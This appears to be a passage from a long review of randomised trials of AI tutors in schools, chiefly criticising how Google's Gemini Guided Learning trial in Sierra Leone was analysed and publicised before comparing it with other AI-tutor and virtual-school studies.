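The trial tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions and gives hints instead of answers. It ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 grade 7 and grade 8 classrooms. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classrooms to Gemini. Teachers in those classrooms were asked to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The teacher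 introduced a topic, students worked on it in pairs, sharing a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

Google and Fab AI found that assignment to Gemini raised mathematics scores by 0.258 SD, with a p-value of 0.029. If Gemini had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3 times in 100.

Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the students who are learning least, led the evaluation, but the trial was not independent of Google. Google DeepMind led the research collaboration, a Google researcher led the writing, and Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work.

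### What the researchers did well

Teachers in both groups received the same day of training before anyone knew which classrooms would get Gemini. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the paper tests. Half the questions covered that term's topics, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier grades. The firm also scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The report lists two of the firm's staff as core contributors, so the firm was not fully independent of the study, but blind scoring gave it little opportunity to favour either group.

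Google and Fab AI also published results that don't flatter Gemini, and most of the criticisms below depend on their own tables.

Some features of the trial may have made the measured effect too small. Thirteen teachers described using Gemini to prepare lessons, although the researchers had told them not to use it outside the designated mathematics lessons. Many teachers taught classrooms in both groups, so the comparison students may have benefited too. One teacher organised extra lessons for a comparison class outside the timetable.

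Other features of the trial could have made the effect look larger. Each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults, and the Gemini lessons included pair work and a set structure as well as a chatbot. Some classrooms also logged more than 24 hours of Gemini use, which is the total for using it in every mathematics lesson for eight weeks. They probably found extra time, but the report doesn't explain where.

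### From 81 classrooms to 48

Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered a much larger trial, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, in September 2025, 18 days before the lessons began. On 27 January 2026 they updated the entry and uploaded a fuller analysis plan.

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | Report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 81 (44 in grade 7, 37 in grade 8) | 48 (16 and 32) | 48 (16 and 32) |
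| Students | About 4,000 | About 2,000 | 1,763 enrolled, 1,423 in the headline result |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.203 SD | 0.257 SD | Not given |
| Random assignment within | School, grade and teacher | School and grade | School and grade |
| Main calculation | Adjusted for starting scores | Adjusted and unadjusted, read together | Adjusted for starting scores |
| Planned subgroups | Grade, English, teacher's mathematics | Grade, English, gender, age | Adds starting mathematics score, omits teacher's mathematics |

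The report doesn't mention the 81 classrooms, but it gives a likely reason for most of the reduction. Students under 13 were not allowed to use Gemini in the trial, so the researchers excluded classrooms with many younger students if the school had nowhere else to put those students. This would explain why 28 of the 33 missing classrooms were in grade 7.

If the researchers excluded those classrooms before random assignment, as seems likely, the comparison is still fair, but it is less precise and provides less evidence about grade 7 students of the usual age. The report should have given the original number and the date of the exclusions.

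The researchers also changed how they assigned classrooms to groups. Under the September design, a teacher with two classrooms in the same grade would normally have had one in each group. In the trial as reported, some teachers taught only Gemini classrooms and others only comparison classrooms, so chance could have put more of the good teachers in one group. The January entry no longer lists teachers as part of the assignment, but it still includes the claim that the method prevents teachers' effects from being confused with Gemini's.

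### The two main results

The two analysis plans differ on what counts as the main result. In the September plan, *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)*, the main result was a comparison of end-of-trial scores, adjusted for students' starting mathematics and reading scores. A comparison that included students without starting scores was secondary. In the January plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the evaluators promoted an unadjusted comparison to a second main result and promised to interpret the two "jointly" and discuss any divergence.

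| Calculation | Students | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End scores only | 1,637 | 0.216 SD | 0.137 | −0.06 to 0.49 |
| Adjusted for starting scores | 1,423 | 0.258 SD | 0.115 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Difference in growth | 1,423 | 0.317 SD | 0.146 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The report's main text gives the 0.258 and a nearly identical estimate that also adjusts for age and gender. The 0.216, which is not statistically significant, appears only in the appendix, without the promised discussion. The appendix also contains the growth calculation, which the January plan had listed as a check rather than a main result.

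Adjusting for starting scores is legitimate. Students took the first test before the researchers assigned classrooms, so Gemini could not have affected it. By chance, the Gemini students started 0.167 SD behind the others. Students who started 1 SD ahead typically finished 0.27 SD ahead, so the Gemini group's lower starting scores would have lowered its final scores by about 0.167 × 0.27, or 0.045 SD. Adding that to 0.216 gives 0.261, very close to the published 0.258. The growth calculation gives a higher figure because it adds the whole starting gap instead of about a quarter of it.

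The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because it removes some of the differences between students that have nothing to do with Gemini. But it excludes the 214 students who took only the final test, most of whom had joined late. The enrolment figures imply that about 108 students joined each group after the first test, so there is no sign that the classrooms with Gemini attracted more late joiners.

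The adjusted result was already the main calculation in the September plan, so Google and Fab AI did not choose it because it turned out to be significant. The evaluators uploaded the January plan 48 days after data collection ended on 10 December, but wrote that they had finalised it before they had access to the final scores. As with the Khanmigo plan, the upload date can't confirm this. Still, someone who had seen the results and wanted to help Google would be unlikely to have promoted the calculation that gave 0.216.

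Readers should still have seen both results together. The results are compatible, with point estimates only 0.04 SD apart, but one interval includes zero and the other only just excludes it, so a reader who sees both is less likely to treat 0.258 as settled.

The trial was also less precise than its designers expected. The minimum detectable effect is roughly 2.8 times the standard error, which was 0.115, so the trial's minimum was about 0.32 SD rather than the expected 0.257 SD. An estimate had to be above about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant. If Gemini's true effect were 0.15 SD, any significant positive estimate would have overstated it by at least half.

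### Students who left

In the Gemini classrooms, 93.3 percent of students who took the first test also took the last one, compared with 90.7 percent in the other classrooms. The gap is small but statistically significant after adjusting for students' characteristics, according to an appendix table. The final registry entry nevertheless has "No" as the answer to whether attrition was correlated with treatment status.

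The rule for handling students who left changed between the plans. In September, the evaluators promised to emphasise worst-case and best-case estimates if assignment to Gemini predicted who left. In January, they promised those estimates only if the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. The report doesn't include them.

A rough version is easy to calculate. The Gemini classrooms kept about 3 percent more students than they would have at the other classrooms' rate. In the worst case for Gemini, those extra students were all top scorers, and removing them would lower the effect by about 0.07 SD, to 0.19. In the best case they were all at the bottom, and the effect would rise to about 0.32. (Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

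The worst case is unlikely. Weaker students were more likely to leave the comparison classrooms, while starting scores made almost no difference to who left the Gemini classrooms. This suggests that the extra students who stayed in the Gemini classrooms were weaker than average, which would have made Gemini look worse, although the difference in who left could be due to chance. The registry answer is still wrong, but correcting it probably wouldn't change the result much.

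### No gain in grade 7

The most important omission from the main text is the result by grade, which both plans specified. The estimated effect of Gemini was −0.078 SD in grade 7 and about 0.35 SD in grade 8, a difference of 0.429 SD. The headline effect of 0.258 SD averages a slight loss in grade 7 and a substantial gain in grade 8.

The grade 7 loss is barely statistically significant, and this kind of calculation tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. Grade 7 had only 16 classrooms, so the result is too weak to conclude that Gemini harmed those students. The difference between the grades is much larger and better supported, with a p-value below 0.01. The trial therefore provides no evidence that Gemini would raise scores at a school choosing a tutor for grade 7.

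The January plan called for a separate calculation for each grade. Google and Fab AI instead used one calculation for both grades so that they could test the difference between them directly. They explained the change in a note under the table, which is a good way to disclose a departure from a plan. But the result of that test appears in neither the main text nor Google's announcement.

The report also highlights that Gemini's effect was 0.195 SD larger for each extra standard deviation in students' starting mathematics scores. On that estimate, a student who started 1 SD below the scale's zero point would gain about 0.06 SD, while a student who started 1 SD above it would gain about 0.45 SD. Neither plan lists starting mathematics scores as a subgroup, so the finding was exploratory and the report should have labelled it that way.

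Google would presumably prefer a tutor that helps struggling students most, so the apparent advantage for stronger students isn't a self-serving finding. Its p-value of 0.002 is also low enough to remain significant after a correction for the handful of subgroups tested. But both grades took the same tests, and grade 8 students probably started with higher scores, so some of that advantage could be a difference between grades. The appendix has no calculation that includes both grade and starting score.

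The trial found no clear evidence that reading ability explains the pattern. Students with higher reading scores did not gain detectably more, although 11 teachers described weak literacy as an obstacle to using Gemini. The September plan also included a comparison of students by their teacher's knowledge of mathematics, which might have helped explain the pattern. The evaluators dropped that comparison from the January plan, and the report has no result for it.

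### The bigger figure for 12 hours

In its publicity, Google also wrote that students who reached the recommended amount of use "saw even bigger gains" of 0.38 SD. Google DeepMind's Zoubin Ghahramani made a similar claim about classrooms that met the 12-hour target, converting the gain into years of learning (Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

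The 0.38 estimates the effect of using Gemini for at least 12 hours. It is roughly 0.258 divided by 0.69, the share of students in the Gemini classrooms who reached 12 hours. This estimate is valid only if students with fewer hours learned nothing extra from Gemini, which is hard to believe of a student who attended for 11 hours.

The report also contains an estimate that avoids this assumption. Each hour of Gemini added 0.016 SD, so 12 hours would add about 0.19 SD, half the advertised figure. This estimate assumes instead that every hour helps equally. But the January plan specified hours of attendance as the measure of use, and neither plan mentions a 12-hour threshold.

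Ghahramani also contrasted the 69 percent with the 5 percent problem. But students in Sierra Leone could not easily ignore Gemini, because the teacher used it during compulsory lessons. The researchers also calculated each student's hours from attendance. The high figure shows that teachers were willing to run the lessons, but it doesn't show that students would use Gemini on their own.

The announcement also goes further than the report on enjoyment. Ghahramani wrote that students reported enjoying mathematics more, but the report's evidence comes from focus groups with teachers, who were very positive about their students' enthusiasm. The report includes no survey of the students' own views after the trial.

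### Missing topics, code and replies

The evaluators had also planned to report results for five areas of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry. Google and Fab AI disclosed that they dropped this analysis because the test had too few questions in each area to give stable scores. The reason is sound, though they could have seen the problem when the test was designed. They might still have been able to report separate results for the term's topics and for the rest of the test, which would show whether the gains went beyond what students had just studied.

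Both plans promised to publish the code for the main calculations. But when the researchers completed the registry entry on 26 May 2026, they answered "No" for program files, public data, and restricted data on request. Outsiders can compare the published tables, but they can't rerun the analysis, examine grade and starting scores together, or calculate the missing bounds properly.

Outsiders also had to wait to compare the plans, because an earlier public version of the registry entry by Khawar and colleagues marks the analysis plan as unavailable. Researchers can have good reasons to hide a plan while a trial is running. The registry recorded the upload dates and a digital fingerprint of each file, so it is possible to check later that nobody swapped the file.

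Neither Google nor Fab AI seems to have publicly addressed the differences between the plans and the report, though that may only be because nobody has asked.

The Sierra Leone trial is the first in a series, and Google has promised to publish the others. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered a mathematics trial in India under a similar title, with about 100 classrooms and lessons due to end in February 2026. No results seem to have appeared yet. In August 2026, Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered a larger science trial in India, with 240 classrooms and a minimum detectable effect of 0.144 SD. They registered it four months after lessons began but uploaded the plan before lessons were due to end.

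### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Google's. In these 12 schools, replacing about half of mathematics lessons with structured, teacher-led sessions in which pairs of students used Gemini probably raised average scores on a credible test. The best estimate is 0.2 to 0.3 SD, but the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 0.5 SD. The gain appears to have come from grade 8, and the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from those of the pair work and the lesson structure.

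That is still a promising result from schools with few qualified teachers and unreliable internet and power. None of the changes between registration and report suggests that the researchers invented the effect or searched for a calculation that would produce one.

Google now uses the result to promote Guided Learning on a Google Cloud product page. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced it was adding the feature to Google Classroom worldwide. Google has published the trial's teacher training materials, so other schools can copy the lessons, but most will have to do so without a field monitor on site. A school that just turns the feature on for students to use at home would be using it in a way the trial didn't test.

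## What trials run without the vendor have found

Google's effect of 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone is more than four times the average in large education trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, by Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis, pooled 141 trials that the Education Endowment Foundation in England and a US government evaluation centre had commissioned. The trials included 1.2 million students, and the average effect was 0.06 SD, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.08.

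These trials tested promising programmes. Applicants to the English foundation had to offer evidence that their programmes worked, yet only 23 percent of the 141 trials found a statistically significant gain. Half of the effects were below about 0.03 standard deviations, and the largest was 0.74. Both funders publish every result, so the average isn't inflated by leaving out unsuccessful trials. They also ask evaluators to compare a programme with another activity rather than with nothing, which tends to make effects smaller.

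Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that with an effect of 0.06 SD, a student picked at random from the programme group would outscore one picked from the comparison group 51.7 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. At 0.25 SD, the figure would be 57 percent.

A small average doesn't mean that most of the programmes failed. The typical confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a trial with an estimated effect of 0.06 SD could not rule out a slight loss or a gain of 0.21 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40 percent of the trials as uninformative, meaning that the data couldn't show whether the programme worked. The Education Endowment Foundation pointed out in its reply, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, that they had counted only each trial's headline result. All the trials also predate AI tutors,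 so 0.06 SD is a reasonable starting expectation for a new programme but not an upper limit.

### Practice software before language models

The US Department of Education tested practice software on a national scale in 2004–05. Mark Dynarski and colleagues, who published the results in 2007, studied 16 reading and mathematics products in 132 schools. Within each school, they randomly assigned teachers to use a product or teach as usual. Test scores were not significantly higher with the software in first-grade reading, fourth-grade reading, sixth-grade mathematics, or algebra.

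The software industry blamed poor training and poor use in classrooms. That may be partly right, but a school that buys software gets ordinary classroom use. A better objection is that the report averaged the products at each level, so weak products could have hidden a good one. A second report in 2009 gave separate results for ten products, and one had a statistically significant benefit. Even if all ten were useless, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in five.

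Later trials found better results for practice software. A 2020 review of education technology experiments by Maya Escueta and colleagues supports gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.20 SD. An AI tutor that adds 0.10 SD compared with ordinary lessons may therefore be no more effective than older software.

### Extra lessons with a chatbot in Nigeria

Most trials of AI tutors involve whoever made the tutor. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent exception. It reports a World Bank trial of Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The paper acknowledges funding from the Mastercard Foundation and mentions no role for Microsoft. The trial was independent of the vendor, but World Bank staff evaluated their own institution's programme, so the evaluation was not independent of the people who wanted the programme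 to succeed.

Students aged about 15 volunteered, and those picked by lottery were offered twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in June and July 2024. In the sessions, students worked in pairs at a computer, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task. The volunteers who weren't picked got no extra sessions.

The widely quoted effect of 0.31 SD comes from a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and only the tutored students had been taught the last two in the sessions. For English, the main outcome, the effect was 0.24 SD (interval roughly 0.10 to 0.37). The best evidence in the paper comes from the schools' end-of-year English exam, because the researchers didn't write it. That exam covered far more than the topics taught in the six weeks of tutoring, and the effect on it was 0.21 SD (0.07 to 0.34).

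The main weakness is that many students missed the final test. Sixty-four percent of those offered the programme took it, compared with 50 percent of the others. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect stays positive and significant even on pessimistic assumptions about who was missing. However, as a rough calculation, equalising the two rates would mean removing about 22 percent of the tutored students who took the test. If those were the top scorers, and scores followed a bell curve, the tutored group's average would fall by about 0.38 SD, more than the whole effect. Adjusting for earlier scores and for differences between schools would make that drop smaller, perhaps much smaller.

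The worst case is also unlikely. Among the students who took the test, the tutored group started only about 0.1 SD ahead, and the researchers adjusted for that. In a review for the World Bank, also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code and reproduced every table and chart. This confirms that the numbers follow from the data, but it doesn't supply the missing scores.

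One school, Idia College, had a third of the tutored students. Without it, the estimated effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, with an interval that just includes zero.

The paper also predicts that a full school year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. This assumes that each extra session would add as much as the first twelve did. None of the 141 trials above found an effect larger than 0.74 SD, so a vendor that quotes the prediction as a finding should lose credibility.

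Eighteen extra hours of supervised English might have helped without a chatbot. The researchers doubt that teacher time explains the result, because tutoring in large groups usually does little. They propose a further trial of one-to-one tutoring by teachers without the technology. Having a comparison group spend the same hours in the computer lab on ordinary exercises would test more directly what Copilot added.

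### Rori in Ghana

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect, 0.36 SD, for Rori, the mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Rising Academies made Rori, ran all 11 schools in the trial and employed one of the paper's four authors. Two of the others were at the University of Oxford and J-PAL.

Five schools were randomly assigned to use Rori and six to carry on as usual. From February to August 2023, students in the five schools used Rori on a phone during two half-hour study periods a week. Their average score on a 35-question test of basic mathematics rose by 5.1 questions, compared with 2.1 in the other six schools.

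The researchers analysed 477 students as if each had been randomly assigned individually, which gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.51 around 0.36 SD. But if differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in students' progress, the interval would run from about zero to above 0.7. With so few schools, one good headteacher or one disrupted term could explain much of the difference.

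The Rori schools also lost more students, with about 30 percent of those who took the first test missing the last one, compared with 20 percent in the other schools. Students who missed the last test had started with lower scores. The paper argues that its result holds because it measures growth only among students who took both tests, but that doesn't solve the problem if the Rori schools lost more of the students who would have grown slowly. The paper also gives inconsistent starting scores for the students who took both tests, with an average of 22.3 in one place and about 20.2 for each group in another.

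Henkel and colleagues reasonably call the study preliminary and advise caution. At about $5 a student, Rori would be worth buying even if its effect were much smaller than 0.36 SD.

### When the researchers build the tutor

A university that builds its own tutor is in much the same position as a vendor, even if it doesn't sell the tutor, because its researchers may want the tutor to work as much as a company would. However, they are usually freer than a company to publish a failure.

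Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a tutor they had built for a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. They worked with the city government and the American Institute in Taiwan. Every student had the same lessons and chatbot, and GPT-4o drafted everyone's practice problems. The two groups differed only in how the software ordered those problems. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm used their chats and code edits to choose the difficulty of the next problem.

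Students given personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher (interval 0.02 to 0.28) on a written exam, taken in person with no devices and marked by outside graders. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The personalised group solved about as many problems as the comparison group, so its higher scores didn't come from extra practice.

The comparison was well controlled, but it didn't test whether a chatbot helps, because every student had one. A vendor of an ordinary chatbot therefore can't cite the 0.15 SD result as evidence for its product. The result covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. As planned, the researchers excluded students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating. They also excluded some whose version of the programme wasn't comparable. Dropout was similar in the two groups, but a school should expect an average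 effect smaller than 0.15 SD across everyone who enrols.

Chung and colleagues equate the effect with six to nine months of schooling by assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. The Hechinger Report called this an eye-catching claim for a course that lasted five months.

The Tennessee chatbot experiment mentioned earlier tested what AI adds to practice software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave their program, NUMI, to more than 6,000 middle-school students, some with AI support and some with the practice software alone. They also randomly assigned whether students had to master a skill before moving on. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but got more of them right. A week later, gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated in material that students had practised with AI in the version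 that required mastery. This is probably the most relevant comparison for a school that already has decent practice software, and the extra benefit from AI looks small.

### A university tutor followed by lower grades

The University of Maryland had built a study assistant on GPT-4o and was considering giving it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked Jing Liu, who directs a research centre at the university, to test it first. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly selected 15 of 30 instructors and gave the assistant to their classes (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The provost co-authored the paper.

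Across 2,379 students, final grades were 0.29 SD lower in classes with the assistant, a difference that is not significant at the 5 percent level. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 SD lower. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 SD.

Those are very large losses for a tool that so few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and that about 40 percent of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and usage was similar throughout the trial, dividing −0.37 by 0.15 gives a loss of about 2.5 SD per user. A loss that size would drop an average student below the first percentile, which a few questions to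 a chatbot can't do.

Either the assistant changed the course even for students who never opened it, or much of the difference has another cause. Instructors might have answered fewer questions or set less online work because the assistant was there. With 15 instructors in each group, chance could also have put a few more strict graders in one group and shifted the average. This is more likely with final grades than with a common exam, because instructors grade differently. Grades may also include credit for online participation, in which case the losses in grades and participation overlap.

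The trial isn't much of a test of tutoring either, because the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor turned on a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11 percent were for practice or test preparation.

Still, the university deserves credit for testing its product before giving it to everyone and publishing the result. The trial is stronger evidence for delaying the rollout than for the claim that AI tutors lower grades.

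### Instructors who designed their own tools

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from a larger university trial. The researchers helped instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects build whatever AI tools they thought their students needed. Some built practice tutors, and others built role-plays in which students questioned simulated managers. Classes were randomly assigned to start immediately or wait a term.

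Compared with the same classes' results in earlier years, exam scores rose by 0.26 SD more in the classes that started immediately than in the others (interval 0.02 to 0.51). Counting by student instead of by class gives a difference of 0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59). Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI to answer those exams.

The study covered 7,200 students, but the exam result rests on only 44 class-terms during the experiment (a class-term is one class in one term). The researchers excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments had changed meaningfully. This rule, which they had registered, makes comparisons with earlier years fairer. It could also bias the result, because adopting AI may lead an instructor to rewrite the exam, which would remove the class from the AI group. The instructors presumably knew what their exams would cover when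 they designed the tools. Of the students who described what they valued, 49 percent mentioned practice and exam preparation.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools rather than imposing tools on them. That doesn't easily explain Maryland's failure, because instructors there could also choose the assistant's course materials and teaching mode. The trials also differed in their subjects, tests and tools, and nobody randomised whether instructors or administrators designed the AI.

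Smaller trials with university students have also had mixed results. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that, among 334 students preparing for an exam, access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD over a textbook alone. Students with unlimited access did better than those who had to read on their own first, contrary to what warnings about AI as a crutch would suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant differences in an introductory marketing course.

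*StudentBench* (2026), from the company Handshake AI, reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The study also included a group with no tutoring, which matters because two ineffective forms of tutoring would also produce equivalent results.

### Software or supervision in Uttar Pradesh

The largest effect in this group of trials came from a study in which the treatment and control schools both had the software. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, all of which had Khan Academy. A randomly chosen group of the schools also got a full-time "lab-in-charge", who kept the internet working, protected practice time, supervised students and coordinated the content with their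 teachers.

Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The public abstract doesn't list the study's funders or any ties to Khan Academy, so a buyer would need to check the full paper before counting the study as independent.

The extra 40 minutes a week add up to about 21 hours. At the average rate that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy in American schools, 21 hours would raise scores by 0.10 SD, or by about 0.18 SD at the rate in their more efficient classrooms. Perhaps an hour of practice raises scores far more in schools where students have few other chances to work at their own level. But the lab-in-charge may also have improved mathematics lessons in ways that had little to do with the software. A group with supervisors and printed exercises instead of software would help to separate these explanations.

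The trial shows that the software achieved much less without the supervisor. A vendor that quoted "half a standard deviation from Khan Academy" would credit the product with the effect of a member of staff. Adding a person isn't always enough. The helpers in the reading trial by Robinson and colleagues increased use by only one to four minutes a week, and scores didn't improve. The Indian supervisors, by contrast, controlled the timetable and the room.

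### The trials side by side

The table lists trials from the most vendor involvement to the least, with the Uttar Pradesh trial last because its vendor ties are unclear. The table includes only a selection of trials. Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* listed 172 randomised trials in December 2026, although some tested lesson planning or treatments for anxiety rather than tutors.

| Trial | The maker's part in the study | What only the treated group got | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
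|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Ran the schools and employed one author | An hour a week with the tutor | 0.36 (about 0 to 0.7, allowing for schools) |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Google led the collaboration and the writing, and its charitable arm supported the work | Structured lessons with the tutor | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) |
| Python tutor, Taipei | Researchers built and analysed it | Personalised order of problems | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) |
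| GPT Tutor, Turkey | Researchers built and analysed it | A chatbot during practice | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.08) |
| NUMI, Tennessee | Researchers built and analysed it | A chatbot inside practice software | Small and imprecise |
| Instructors' tools, 19 universities | Instructors built them with the researchers' help | Various AI tools | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Study assistant, Maryland | University built it, and its provost is an author | Access to the assistant | −0.29 (includes zero) |
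| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Supplied the product and usage records | Khan Academy with its tutor, mostly instead of other software | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |
| Copilot, Nigeria | No apparent role | 18 hours of sessions after school | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.37) |
| Khan Academy, Uttar Pradesh | Unclear | A supervisor (both groups had the software) | Almost 0.5 |

(*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the 2025 trial by Google and Eedi, isn't in the table because it measured percentages of correct answers.)

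Leaving aside Uttar Pradesh, where both groups used the same software, the two trials with the closest vendor involvement were those of Rori, which had the highest effect, and Gemini, which tied for second with the instructors' tools. The results only partly fit what someone suspicious of vendors would expect, because the lowest figure also comes from a tutor's maker, and the Nigerian trial, which had no apparent vendor role, found almost the same effect as Google's.

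Where the trials took place fits the results at least as well as who ran them. Rori, Gemini and Copilot were all tested in West Africa and produced effects between 0.24 and 0.36 SD. In each case, students moved from ordinary schooling to organised sessions with a tutor. The Tennessee students who got Khanmigo were compared with students in remedial sessions that mostly used other software, which made it much harder to show a benefit. If Google had run the Tennessee trial and outside researchers had run the one in Sierra Leone, the effects might have been much the same.

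There are also far too few trials to separate these explanations. The eight numerical effects above the last row have an SD of about 0.2. With that much variation, if vendor involvement added 0.1 SD to a trial's result, a reviewer would need roughly 60 trials with the vendor and 60 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference could come from the settings vendors choose. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues avoided much of this problem for older products by comparing vendors' and outsiders' studies of the same programme, but hardly any AI tutor has had enough trials to allow this.

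The table is more useful for judging whether a new claim is unusual. A gain of 0.25 SD from adding organised chatbot sessions in a West African school would be in line with three earlier trials, though none of them isolated the chatbot's effect. The same gain in an American school that already uses practice software would be about four times the Khanmigo result, so the vendor should have to explain what its tutor does differently.

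## The record of online and virtual schools

The trials of AI tutors described so far lasted from a few weeks to two school years. Virtual schools have a much longer record. American companies have offered a full education at home by computer since about 2001, promising lessons fitted to each child. Researchers have followed some of the early students into the workforce.

Most virtual-school students attend charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local school district. These schools charge no tuition and have no entrance requirements. More than 500,000 American students attended fully virtual public schools in 2021–22, according to *Virtual Charter Students Have Worse Labor Market Outcomes as Young Adults* (Yoo, Domina and colleagues, 2023).

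Schaffhauser (2018), in *Student Outcomes for Online School System Go Toe-to-Toe with Traditional School Results*, describes the routine at Connections Academy, one of the largest chains. Students do about 30 hours of schoolwork a week, partly on software and partly offline. Certified teachers plan the work, but a parent or another adult serves as a "learning coach" who keeps the child on task. The school expects coaches to spend about five hours a day up to grade 5, two or three hours in the middle grades and half an hour in high school.

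Pearson, the education publisher, owns the company behind Connections Academy. Its larger rival was K12 Inc., now Stride. California allows only non-profits to run charter schools, so K12 worked there through contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State settles with online charter accused of financial violations*, the state alleged that the non-profit schools bought nearly all their management, technology, curriculum and teaching services from K12. The company denied controlling the schools, but it supplied the product, managed the schools and published figures on student performance.

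### Comparing online students with similar students

CREDO's 2015 study covered 158 online charter schools in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The researchers compared each online student with a "virtual twin" constructed from students in the same grade with similar earlier test scores and backgrounds. The twins attended the ordinary public schools where the online student would probably have gone. Over a year, online students fell behind their twins by 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.10 SD in reading. In reading, online schools made far weaker gains in 13 states but showed no significant difference in two, Education Week (2015) reported.

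K12, whose affiliated schools taught more than a third of online charter students in 2013, replied that these students were too unusual to be matched with legitimate twins. It also complained that the 2012–13 test scores were old. According to Education Week, CREDO answered that they were the latest available for a full comparison.

Online schools did about as badly in CREDO's 2023 study as in its 2015 study. *A Closer Look*, by Woodworth, Raymond and Lee, summarises the 2023 results, and its chart shows losses of 124 days of learning in mathematics and 58 in reading (the text misprints the first figure as 128). The 2015 losses were 180 and 72 days, but CREDO changed the rate it uses to convert SD into days between the two studies. At the 2023 rate, 124 days is about 0.21 SD and 58 days is 0.10 SD, so the loss in reading was the same as in 2015 and the loss in mathematics was only slightly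 smaller. Of the 135 online schools, 90 percent did worse than ordinary schools in mathematics and one did better.

Woodworth and colleagues also found that over a third of online students grew faster than their twins. They conclude that these students did better online than they would have done elsewhere, but this doesn't follow. Some would outgrow their twins by luck even if online schooling lowered every student's growth by exactly 0.21 SD. If students' growth typically differed from their twins' by 0.5 SD for reasons unrelated to the school, about a third would come out ahead. They also suspect, reasonably, that the schools use these students in their marketing. A school could truthfully advertise such students' fast progress without having helped any of them.

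Fitzpatrick, Berends and colleagues (2020) compared Indiana students who switched to a virtual charter school with their former classmates, and summarised the study in Brookings' *Virtual charter schools and online learning during COVID-19*. They used state records from 2011 to 2017 for grades 3 to 8, and matched students on race, sex, poverty and earlier achievement. Students who switched lost about a third of a standard deviation in English and about half a standard deviation in mathematics, and they didn't catch up in later years.

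The researchers then applied the same method to students who had moved to in-person charter schools and found no loss. If changing schools or choosing a charter explained the low scores, those students should have lost ground too. The check isn't conclusive, because families may choose virtual schools for different reasons than in-person charters.

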